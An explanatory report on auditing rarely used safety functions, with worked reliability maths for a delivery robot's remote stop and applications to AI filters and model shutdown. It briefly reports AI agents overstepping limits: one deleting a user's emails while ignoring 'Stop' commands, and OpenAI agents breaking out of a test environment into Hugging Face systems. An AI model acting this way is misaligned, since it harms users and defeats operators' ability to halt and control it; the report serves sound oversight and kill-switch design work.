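# Auditing rarely exercised safety functions in deployed AI systems

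## What a rarely exercised safety function is and why its faults stay hidden

A rarely exercised safety function is a part of a machine or software system that prevents or limits harm when something goes wrong, but almost never has to act. Examples include the fire extinguisher in an aircraft engine and the emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant. AI systems now have many such functions too. Because such a function is rarely used, it can break without anyone noticing, and unless somebody tests it, the owner discovers the fault only in an emergency.

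A small delivery robot that drives along pavements at walking pace has a remote stop. When an operator in a control room sees trouble on the camera picture, they press a button that sends a command over the mobile network, and the robot's controller cuts the motors and applies an emergency brake. If nobody has pressed the button for three years, the owner knows only that the stop worked at the last press. Since then, the modem may have lost its registration with the network, a software update may have changed the format of the command, or the emergency brake may have seized. The robot would go on delivering groceries as before with any of these faults.

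Safety engineers have standard terms for this situation. The *safety function* is the whole chain from sensing the danger to completing the action, so a frozen camera picture disables the remote stop just as a seized brake does. A *demand* is a real situation that calls for the function, such as the robot rolling towards a busy road. A *latent fault* stops the function from working but stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US aviation rule, has nearly the same definition. A *proof test* is a scheduled test meant to reveal latent faults so that they can be repaired. Under the definition in IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, the purpose of finding a hidden failure is to bring the system back as close to new as is practical (reproduced in Green and Bell, *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator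 for designers and end users*, 2017).

The last term is the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that the function does not work when a demand comes, averaged over time. It is an average because the chance changes between tests. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that the probability of an undetected dangerous failure grows with time until someone finds and repairs the failure. The robot's stop is most likely to work just after a good test and least likely to work just before the next one. If no one ever tests it, the chance that it has failed keeps rising.

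HSE also distinguishes dangerous failures from safe ones, which cause a spurious trip. If a robot's stop engages for no reason, the robot blocks the pavement and somebody comes to repair it. People therefore fix these faults, and the faults that remain in the fleet tend to be the ones that prevent the stop from engaging.

### Wheels and stops

When a delivery robot's wheel jams, the robot stops, the delivery is late, and the control room hears about it within minutes, so no scheduled test is needed to find the fault. Other faults go unnoticed in normal operation. Nowlan and Heap (1978) built a theory of aircraft maintenance partly on this difference in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a book that the two United Airlines managers wrote for the US Department of Defense. They used the term "hidden functions" for functions whose failure is not evident to the crew in the course of its normal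 duties.

An engine's fire detector is active whenever the engine runs, but the crew cannot tell a dead detector from a working one when there is no fire. The extinguisher does nothing until there is a fire, so the crew doesn't learn whether it works until then. The remote stop has both kinds of part. Its receiver listens for a command all day, while its brake has not moved in three years. A single component can also have both a visible function and a hidden one. The robot's controller steers every minute, so a steering fault would soon show, but its code for handling a stop command has not run since the stop was last pressed. Under Nowlan and Heap's rule, maintenance planners must treat an item as a hidden-function item if the loss of even one of its functions would go unnoticed.

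A hidden failure, as Nowlan and Heap define it, harms nobody unless a second event occurs. They give the example of two items that each have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a given flight. If both work at take-off and fail independently, both will fail during the same flight once in 10,000 flights (0.01 × 0.01). If one has already failed at take-off, only the other has to fail, which happens once in 100 flights. The risk is then a hundred times higher, and nobody on board could have seen any difference. For the robot, the two items are the navigation software that keeps it out of the road and the stop that halts it when the navigation goes wrong.

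### What silence can mean

Three years without an activation can mean that no danger arose or that the function had failed. An owner may find the record reassuring in either case. For the remote stop, it matters which log the owner reads. If an operator pressed the button but the command got lost on the network, the robot's log would have no entry, just as if nobody had pressed it. The log at the operator's console would show whether anyone pressed the button.

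Functions that have to sense the danger themselves leave no such second log. Suppose the robot also has a bumper sensor that halts it on contact, and that a working sensor would trip at random about once in ten years. The probability that a working sensor stays silent for three years is e^(−0.3), or about 74 per cent, while a dead one is certain to stay silent. An owner who began with a 5 per cent suspicion that the sensor was dead should therefore raise it to 6.6 per cent after three silent years. If somebody would certainly have noticed any collision that a dead sensor missed, the suspicion should stay at 5 per cent, because three years with neither a trip nor a collision are equally likely whether or not the sensor works. The quiet record doesn't make the sensor more trustworthy in either case, and new faults have had three years to develop.

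The fleet as a whole is another matter. On the same assumption 200 robots should produce about 60 trips in three years. If there were none, the owner would have good reason to suspect a *common-cause fault*, meaning one fault that disables many units or several redundant parts at once, such as a bug in a shared software version. (The estimate of one trip in ten years might also be badly wrong.)

Something like this happened at the AI company Anthropic, whose language models work behind classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers were off on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, counts 133 million exchanges in that period. According to a Russian account of the company's risk report,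 *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an internal flag meant only for Anthropic's employees switched off the blocking and the logging together. The traffic reached no monitoring system, so there were no alerts, just as there would have been none if nobody had made a dangerous request.

To find out which of the two it had been, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to review all the conversations from the period. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and a close reading of 62 found no clear malicious use. So it seems the function was not working and the danger was mostly absent as well. The classifiers did not contribute to the good outcome, and Anthropic concluded that other problems it did not know about had become more likely.

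Spare copies do not solve this problem if they run the same software. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper on protecting particle accelerators, opens with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The rocket had two identical navigation units, one active and one on standby. Both ran code from the older Ariane 4, and on this trajectory both failed because a number was too large for its 16-bit format. The standby unit shut down 72 milliseconds before the active one, so the standby could not take over. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence.

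Hardware wears, and engineers can estimate how often a modem or a brake will fail. Software faults come from specification and design instead of wear, and Carrone argues that nobody can deduce software's reliability from random failure rates or test it for long enough to be highly confident in it. This limits the use of PFD for AI systems. A PFD for the robot's stop is a reasonable estimate for the brake but a much weaker one for the code that commands it.

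### Diagnosis, proof test and audit

*Automatic self-diagnosis* runs continuously, without human help. The robot and the control room might exchange a short signal every second, with an alarm that sounds if the signal stops. Nowlan and Heap noted that designers can usually make a hidden function evident by adding instruments, and this is the cheapest remedy where it works. The law sometimes relies on such diagnosis. The D.C. Code, which governs delivery robots in Washington, requires a robot that loses communication to alert its operator and, if the operator cannot take direct control, to come to a stop off the roadway. That automatic stop is another safety function, which can have latent faults of its own. The diagnosis also covers less than it seems to, because the signal shows that the link works but not whether the brake will close.

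A *proof test* is meant to find faults that diagnosis cannot detect. Someone presses the button while the robot is driving and measures how long it takes to stop. Even this can miss faults. The reasons HSE lists include components that a test would destroy, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, and hazards to the testers. Green and Bell add tests outside normal operating conditions and tests that never check whether a valve has closed fully. A stop test on a level depot floor with a perfect radio signal has the same weakness because it does not try the brake on a wet slope at the edge of network coverage. A proof test's *test coverage* is the share of latent faults it can reveal. HSE notes that PFD calculations typically assume the test finds every fault, though in practice it sometimes does not.

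An *audit* in this report checks that the right tests exist, that people carry them out, and that the results mean what their owners say they mean, but it does not run the tests itself. This definition is wider than the one used in process plants. *Don't Confuse a Functional Safety Audit with a Functional Safety Assessment* (Chemical Processing, 2017) explains that an audit there reviews documents and records to see whether the management system is in place, up to date and in use. Judging whether the work is adequate falls to a separate "functional safety assessment", which needs people with specialist competence. The article lists errors that assessments found and that an audit would almost certainly have missed, including reliability calculations with failure rates set too low and protective layers that were not independent of each other.

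Paperwork alone is poor evidence that a rarely used safety function works. An auditor who looked only for dates and signatures would pass the fleet's remote stop even if the test had only ever checked that the robot acknowledged the command. So the auditor has to ask what a pass proves. Green and Bell want records to state the condition in which the tester found the function, any faults, and whether it would have worked in a real emergency. The auditor also has to look for functions and places missing from the list. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its earlier risk report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers on those platforms were still off.

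### Where the practice comes from

Process plants, nuclear power stations and airlines had to solve this problem well before AI developers. The process industry works to IEC 61511, which derives from a general standard, IEC 61508, and British inspectors assess chemical sites against both. Nuclear plants have a related standard, IEC 61513. In aviation, Nowlan and Heap reduced scheduled maintenance to four kinds of task. Three prevent failures: inspecting parts for early signs of failure, overhauling them at a set age, and discarding them at a set age. The fourth, which they named failure-finding, is checking for failures that have already happened without the crew noticing. They reported that some hidden functions, such as an engine's fire-warning system, were important enough to test before every flight.

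The FAA was still using safety criteria from 1970 when it issued a new rule in 2024. Until then, the industry inspected for significant latent failures by custom. Under the new rule, manufacturers seeking certification must limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two combined failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. Any maintenance tasks their safety assessments show to be necessary become part of the aeroplane's airworthiness limitations.

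Several kinds of AI system have safety functions that are rarely exercised, so their faults can stay hidden. A driverless car has emergency manoeuvres, such as pulling over after a sensor failure or staying put after a crash, that most journeys never require. A trading firm has a kill switch that cancels its algorithm's open orders and blocks new ones. A language model's safeguards against misuse may run constantly, screening every message, but few of those messages are part of a real attempt to build a weapon.

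The fourth is the shutdown of a deployed model. Jacobs's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* describes a case from 2026. The US administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, including access by foreign-born staff in the United States, and the company took its Fable 5 model down entirely until the two sides reached an agreement. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards, but a legal restriction forced the complete shutdown, and a list of purely technical emergencies would have left that out. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a bill that was in a House committee in late November would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

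### What makes a test due

Each of these functions needs a rule for when its next proof test falls due. With a *time-based interval*, the test falls due after a fixed calendar time, regardless of how much the system has been used. With a *usage-based interval*, it falls due after a fixed amount of operation, such as hours driven or requests answered. A *change-triggered test* falls due when the model, software, settings or surroundings have changed since the last test. These rules can set very different test dates for the same robot. A robot that spends the winter in a depot moves closer to a time-based test but adds no driving hours. A single overnight update can alter the stop on all 200 robots before either the calendar count or the usage count has moved by more than a day.

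## Listing the safety functions and estimating how often each is needed

An owner can choose among these rules only after listing the safety functions and estimating how often each one is needed in operation. The delivery robot has at least three functions that stop it: the remote stop, the halt when the bumper sensor trips, and the automatic halt when the robot loses its signal. The remote stop depends on the emergency brake, but suppose the automatic halt uses only the motors. A robot that loses its signal every week would then build up a long record of successful halts without ever using the brake. The list therefore has to include the parts that each function uses.

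### The chain behind one button

A safety function usually has five steps: something senses the danger, a person or program decides to act, a command travels to the machine, a mechanism acts, and a signal confirms that the action is complete. For each step, the owner notes whether ordinary operation exercises it and would therefore reveal a fault.

| Link | In the remote stop | What a normal day exercises | What a normal day leaves idle |
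|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | The camera picture reaches the operator | The camera and the screen | The view in rare conditions, such as heavy glare |
| Decide | The operator sees trouble and presses the button | Watching and steering | The button, and the judgement to press it |
| Transmit | The stop command crosses the mobile network | The radio link, which carries position reports all day | The stop command's own format |
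| Act | The controller cuts the motors, and the brake-release circuit lets a spring close the emergency brake | The motors, which halt at every kerb | The stop routine, the brake-release circuit and the brake |
| Confirm | The robot reports that it is standing with the brake closed | Speed reports | The brake-closed signal |

Control room staff will learn of a dead radio within minutes, but a dead brake-release circuit can go unnoticed for years. Even a connection in regular use can carry a function that is rarely used. TMTPost (2026) describes an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through other software, which began deleting its user's emails in bulk. The user, Summer Yue, sent repeated "Stop" commands from her phone and got no response. The agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she interrupted the process at the computer. According to a review, this happened because the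 safety instructions had dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. A check of the phone connection would probably have found nothing wrong.

The idle links may also be the ones that fail most often. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, work through a safety function on a gas flare, in which a sensor measures pressure, a logic unit decides, and a valve opens. They assume *failure rates* (how often latent faults arise) of 1 per million hours for the sensor, 0.1 for the logic unit and 3 for the valve. The total is 4.1 per million hours, or one latent fault in about 28 years, and the valve accounts for 73 per cent of it. The figures are hypothetical, but the researchers say they are close to handbook values.

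The decision to use a safety function can fail even when all the equipment works. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

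The owner should write down who may decide and how long the decision takes. According to the commentator Goryachev, OpenAI told Congress in September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert about a misbehaving model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company wants shutdowns for severe issues to become fully autonomous. Half an hour may be fast enough for some harms but too slow for a delivery robot, which covers seven metres in five seconds at walking pace.

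### Functions that run constantly and act rarely

Some safety functions look well exercised because they run constantly, even though they rarely intervene. A classifier might scan ten million requests a day and block one in a million. Its dashboard would show ten million daily operations, but the code that interrupts an answer would run only ten times. If an update broke that code, the other 9,999,990 requests would go through as before. The request count is good evidence that the classifier is switched on and fast enough, but very weak evidence that blocking works.

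The count of blocks is more useful when traffic is large. If a platform averages ten blocks a day, a day with none should happen by chance about once in sixty years, so an alarm on missing blocks would catch a complete failure quickly. A small platform with 20,000 requests a day should average one block every fifty days, so it has a 55 per cent chance of a month without blocks even when everything works. The owner needs a separate count for each platform, because blocks on a large one can hide their absence on a small one. A company-wide total would probably have looked normal during the eleven months when Anthropic's contractor platforms had no working filters.

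An owner should record scans, blocks and genuine attempts at misuse separately, and count only the genuine attempts as demands, including any that the classifier missed. A block may not be a demand, because the blocked request may be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that the company deliberately set to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, with a wider margin for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. The user gets a notice and the request goes to a weaker model. These blocks annoy programmers, but they exercise the blocking path, and a sudden fall in their number would be a warning sign. They give much less information about whether the classifier would recognise a well-disguised attack.

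### Estimating the demand rate

To estimate a demand rate, the owner divides the number of demands by the time over which they could have occurred. Most of the work is finding the demands. The owner should start with the console log, but some of the presses in it are practice or mistakes. The log also leaves out times when the robot was in danger and nobody pressed the button, perhaps because a passer-by pulled the robot back from the kerb. These near misses count as demands too, and the owner has to look for them in complaints, incident reports and stored camera footage.

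Suppose the records of the 200 robots cover fifteen months, or 250 robot-years. The console log shows 31 presses, of which nine were practice or mistakes. Footage and complaints add three near misses to the remaining 22. That makes 25 demands in 250 robot-years, or 0.1 per robot-year, so the fleet should expect 20 a year. The rest of the worked example uses these two rates, but they are uncertain. If demands arrive at random, a count of 25 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a fleet rate of about 13 to 30 a year.

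The estimate could not have come from one robot's history. A robot that faced one demand a year on average would still have a 5 per cent chance of going three years without any, so such a record barely rules out a rate ten times the fleet's average. The fleet's average, however, hides differences between robots. If 20 robots on a steep route account for half of the fleet's demands, each of them faces 0.5 a year and the other 180 face fewer than 0.06 each. New routes and better navigation software also change the rate, so the estimate needs a date and a software version.

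The owner needs both the fleet figure and the unit figure because some parts serve every robot and others serve only one. The control-room console handles all 20 demands a year. Each brake faces one in ten years on average, which is the robot's whole service life, and about 74 of the 200 brakes will never face one at all. Operators may therefore have plenty of experience of successful stops while most of the brakes have been through one stop or none. (How many successes it takes to show that a function is reliable is a harder question, and 20 a year is not many.)

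### The boundary at one demand a year

Safety engineers treat a function differently once demands on it become frequent. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a guide from a testing company, sets out the three modes in IEC 61508. A function that acts only on demand is in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. A function in continuous mode keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, as the robot's steering does when it keeps the robot on the pavement. Lundteigen and colleagues give the same once-a-year boundary for IEC 61511.

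At 0.1 demands a year, the remote stop is well within low-demand mode. The classifier blocks only a small share of requests, ten a day, but if even one block in a thousand is a genuine attempt, it faces more than three demands a year and belongs in high-demand mode. Its owner should determine the mode separately for each kind of harm, since a filter against biological weapons may go years without a genuine attempt.

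For a low-demand function, the rate of harmful events is the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. If the remote stop had a PFD of 1 per cent, 20 demands a year would lead to 0.2 failures to stop a year, or one every five years. This formula doesn't work when demands are frequent, because the next demand soon exposes any fault. Analog Devices, a chip maker, explains in an engineering blog that harmful events then cannot occur more often than hidden dangerous faults arise. Engineers therefore rate high-demand functions by dangerous failures per hour.

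The two measures give the same limit at about one demand a year. The lowest grade of reliability in the standards allows a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of up to 0.1 under one measure, and up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours under the other. A function with a PFD of 0.1 and one demand every 10,000 hours, a little over a year, fails on average once per 100,000 hours.

Auditors may still encounter an older definition of low-demand mode. *Mode of operation (SIL)*, an entry in the dictionary of the standards body IEC, adds a second condition that demands come no more than twice as often as proof tests. Lundteigen and colleagues call this condition outdated. They describe it as two tests between demands, but their formula and the dictionary's wording both allow two demands between tests. The robot's stop would fail the condition only if the owner tested it less often than once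 every twenty years.

If the demand rate is wrong, the test schedule will be too. When Lundteigen and colleagues raised the demands on their flare from 2 to 20 a year and held the tolerable accident rate constant, the required PFD fell from 0.005 to 0.0005 and the number of proof tests rose from 3.6 to 35.9 a year. They warn that testing many times a year wears the equipment. The robot's owner would do well to repeat the calculation at 30 demands a year, the upper end of the estimate, before choosing an interval.

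### Shutdown as several functions

For a deployed AI model, "shutdown" is too broad to be a single entry in the list. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divides the possible stops into intervention levels, from chips and buildings to the software and networks through which a system acts. Each level has at least one owner with technical control, who may not be the developer. The actions at each level range from narrow to broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and an infrastructure operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

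Perez names six places to stop a running agent and the party that typically controls each. The deployer in this table is the firm that puts the agent into use.

| Where the stop acts | Who typically controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's access to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's program, which may retry or find another route |
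| The server that runs the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The same program, if it starts again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The agent's program and the calls it has already made |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on outside systems |

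Each safety function listed needs its own chain, demand rate and proof test, and some, such as cutting the power, are weaker than they look. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

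Which stop works depends on the kind of incident. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a provider can block a malicious customer's access, whereas an agent that has escaped without the deployer's knowledge may require several broader stops at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face ended the break-in before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI took four more days to identify the agents as its own. A list of only OpenAI's stops would have omitted the one that worked, because Hugging Face controlled it.

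For that reason, a list entry should include more than the name of a switch. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest questions to settle before anyone orders a shutdown: where the incident originates, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who owns that stop and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. If the owner's telephone number is out of date, the transmit link has a latent fault.

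### A blunt stop without a selective one

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it also withdrew Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off every user of the two models. Its other models stayed available.

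An auditor would record two functions here. The first, withdrawing a model from everyone, worked in under five hours. The second, withdrawing it only from people of particular nationalities, did not exist, and Anthropic met the order only because withdrawing the model from everyone covered those people too. As a result, general users had no Fable 5 until 1 July. Such wide disruption can also delay the decision to stop, and Axios reports that officials had spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model before they sent the letter.

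This was a real demand, but an easy one in some respects, because the company had warning, its staff could prepare, and the model was not resisting. Rehearsals would provide more evidence, but in Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says there is no public knowledge of AI companies doing anything like a fire drill. Demand rates are hard to estimate from so few events. If a developer has withdrawn a model once in three years, the true rate could be anywhere from once in 120 years to nearly twice a year, a range that includes both low and high demand.

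### What public incident records can add

With so little data of their own, owners may turn to public records. Perez examined the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, which catalogues reported harms and near harms and held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. He then removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

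Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, or about 80 per cent. A stop counted only if it interrupted the harm while it was happening. A security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall in 2016 therefore counts as unstopped, although the mall docked its robots within days. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

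In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it, as on the escalator. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. For agentic systems such as driverless cars and patrol robots, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 such cases.

The study's split between unused and absent stops is less reliable than its other results. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. In 273 of the 972 cases, one model coded the stop as available and the other as absent, and where no other rule decided the case, Perez counted the stop as available. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The large share of legal gaps depends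 partly on a rule that classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. The finding that most recorded incidents ran to completion is more reliable, since the figure was still 82.6 per cent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

Even so, 80 per cent is not a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because the database covers things that went wrong and, as Perez acknowledges, is less likely to include a stop that averts harm. It also doesn't record the hours of trouble-free operation needed to calculate a demand rate. When an operator halts a delivery robot a metre from the road, the only record may be one line in the console log, so the owner has to count such stops from the log.

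## Setting a time-based interval

If the owner tests every robot's stop once per fixed interval T, a short formula relates T to the failure rate and the expected number of failed stops.

### From a failure rate to failed stops

Assume that latent faults arise at a constant failure rate λ, so that a stop that works today is as likely to fail next week as in any later week. Just after a good proof test, the chance of a latent fault is zero. At a time t after the test it is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is almost the same as λt. The chance therefore climbs in nearly a straight line to about λT just before the next test, which brings it back to zero. The average height of the line is half its final height:

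PFD ≈ λT/2

Green and Bell explain the factor of one half differently: on average, a fault arises midway through the interval, so it stays hidden for half of it. They accept the linear approximation while λT is below 0.1.

Suppose the robot's stop has a failure rate of 0.02 a year, or one latent fault in 50 robot-years. This first estimate may come from a handbook, and test records can correct it later. With yearly tests, the PFD is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01. Across the fleet of 200 robots, four stops fail each year and each stays broken for six months on average, so about two robots are driving without a working stop at any moment. With 20 demands a year, this gives the 0.2 failed stops a year already calculated for a PFD of 1 per cent. At the upper estimate of 30 demands, there would be 0.3 failed stops a year, or one every three years and a few months.

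This calculation assumes that demands come evenly throughout the interval. Suppose they all come on icy pavements between December and February. If the owner tests at the start of March, the next winter's demands come nine to twelve months after the test, and about 1.75 per cent of them will fail. Moving the test to the end of November cuts that to 0.25 per cent without adding any tests.

The formula also works only if tests find most faults before a demand exposes them. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1. For the robot with yearly tests, the product is 0.1, which is acceptable.

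### Integrity levels and the failure-finding interval

The standards for process plants sort low-demand safety functions by PFD into four bands called *safety integrity levels* (SIL). The bands below come from Green and Bell, and the other columns apply them to the robot fleet.

| Level | PFD | Failed stops a year at 20 demands | Longest test interval at λ = 0.02 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 2 | About 10 years |
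| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.2 | 1 year |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.002 to 0.02 | About 5 weeks |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.0002 to 0.002 | Under 4 days |

A function's level therefore depends on its test schedule. In Green and Bell's example, a function with about 0.014 latent faults a year has a PFD of 0.007 with yearly tests, which puts it in SIL 2. If the owner tests every two years instead, the PFD is 0.014 and the same equipment drops to SIL 1. If an auditor finds that a plant has skipped a year's tests, the function may no longer meet its level.

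The robot's stop is exactly on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and nobody knows λ precisely enough to tell which level it meets. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook used in the Norwegian oil industry, warns that a function can meet its target on average and still miss it just before a test. The robot's PFD is 0.02 at that point. According to *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* (Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck, 2016), IEC 61511 requires not only a low enough PFD but also a minimum of spare equipment for each level, to compensate for design flaws that the PFD leaves out.

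An owner who starts from a target can solve the same formula for T:

T = 2 × PFD / λ

In reliability-centred maintenance, which began with Nowlan and Heap, the time between tests is called the *failure-finding interval*. Suppose the owner will tolerate one failed stop in ten years. With 20 demands a year, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) must be 0.1/20 = 0.005, and the owner must test every six months. With 30 demands a year, the interval is four months. The formula doesn't give the tolerable rate of failed stops, which depends on how often a failed stop ends in a collision and how bad the collision would be.

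### Faults that the test cannot reveal

So far, every test has found every fault. If a test has coverage C, the remaining share, 1 − C, stays hidden until a better test, an overhaul or the end of the robot's life. These faults accumulate over the whole life L, here ten years, so the formula needs a second term:

PFD ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

The depot test on a level floor might reveal 70 per cent of latent faults. Running that test more often does little, because it affects only the first term.

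| Schedule | Coverage | PFD from faults the test can reveal | PFD from other faults | Total PFD | Failed stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 100% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| Yearly | 70% | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.74 |
| Quarterly | 70% | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| Yearly, with a full overhaul after five years | 70% | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.44 |
| Yearly | 95% | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.29 |

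Testing four times as often lowers the PFD by about a seventh. A better yearly test, perhaps one that adds a wet slope and a weak radio signal, lowers it by more than half. Even daily tests at 70 per cent coverage would leave a PFD of at least 0.03.

HSE makes the same point with a valve that a plant can test fully only every four years. In this hypothetical example, the valve has a PFD of 0.032. Moving the valve partway every three months, which reveals some of the ways it can fail, lowers the PFD to 0.015. Doing this every hour would lower it only to 0.014.

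The coverage estimate, C, matters more than the choice between yearly and quarterly tests. An error of ten percentage points in C changes the robot's PFD by 0.009, while switching from yearly to quarterly tests changes it by about 0.005. C is often little better than a guess. Gabriel and colleagues found that few manufacturers publish coverage figures, especially for valves and other parts that carry out the final action. Green and Bell recommend listing the ways each part can fail and judging which ones the test would catch.

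The rule about demand rates no longer holds for faults that the test misses, because 0.1 demands a year over ten years comes to exactly 1. Real demands will uncover many of these faults before the ten years are up. If the owner repairs each robot after a failed stop, such faults cause about 0.44 failed stops a year, not the 0.6 that the formula gives. The formula errs on the safe side here, but only because failed stops in real emergencies reveal faults that the test missed.

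Another group of faults is present from the start and so does not accumulate. Hauge and colleagues give the example of a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port. This test cannot reveal that the main port is blocked. Some of these faults come from the design or the installation. If the robot's brake was always too weak for a loaded robot on a wet slope, its chance of failing there is the same on the first day as in the tenth year. The handbook adds a fixed probability to the PFD for faults that no functional test reveals, and this term does not depend on T.

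### When testing reduces protection

More frequent tests can make a function less available. According to *Nuclear plant reliability analysis. Optimization of test intervals for standby systems*, testing takes the system out of service and can wear it out early.

Suppose a test takes the stop out of service for a time d while the robot goes on driving. With one test per interval, the stop is unavailable for a fraction d/T of the time, so the total is

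λT/2 + d/T

A longer interval raises λT/2 and lowers d/T. The sum is smallest where the two are equal:

T = √(2d/λ)

For a two-hour test (0.00023 of a year) and λ = 0.02, the best interval is 0.15 years, or about 55 days, which leaves the stop unavailable 0.3 per cent of the time. Weekly tests would raise that to 1.2 per cent, slightly worse than testing once a year. Any interval between one and three months keeps it below 0.4 per cent. No interval brings this single stop into SIL 3, although testing every five weeks appeared sufficient in the table of levels. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare extend the calculation to include repair time, and *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* (Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely, 1981) tabulates optimum intervals for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

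Parking the robot during the test easily avoids this problem. A parked robot needs no remote stop, so d is zero for safety purposes. Hauge and colleagues separate planned downtime from hidden faults for a similar reason, since operators know about planned downtime and can take precautions. However, parked robots can't make deliveries. Testing 200 robots every 55 days takes about 2,600 robot-hours a year, compared with 400 for a yearly test.

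A test can also leave a fault behind. The handbook mentions safety devices that stay in override after maintenance because somebody forgot to reset them. If a technician leaves one robot in 200 in test mode, and nobody notices until the next test, this adds 0.005 to the PFD. The interval doesn't affect this figure, because shorter intervals mean more mistakes but each lasts less time. A final check that the stop is live again would do more good than any change to T.

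Low coverage further weakens the case for frequent tests. At 70 per cent coverage, the best interval lengthens to 66 days because each test finds less. The total is then 0.033, only slightly below the 0.037 for yearly tests.

### Two channels and the faults they share

If testing alone can't reach the target, the owner can add a second stop. Suppose the robot has two complete chains, each with its own radio, controller and brake, and either can halt it. If their faults are independent, the chance that both are dead at time t is about (λt)², and its average over the interval is

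PFD ≈ (λT)²/3

With yearly tests this is 0.00013, about 75 times lower than for one chain. Squaring the single-chain PFD of 0.01 would give 0.0001, which is too low because both chains' failure probabilities peak together, just before the test. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) derives a general formula for systems that need any M of N identical parts. Here, one of two is enough.

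They left common-cause faults for later work, and these usually decide the result. Engineers write β for the share of a chain's latent faults that disable both chains at once. The PFD then becomes

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

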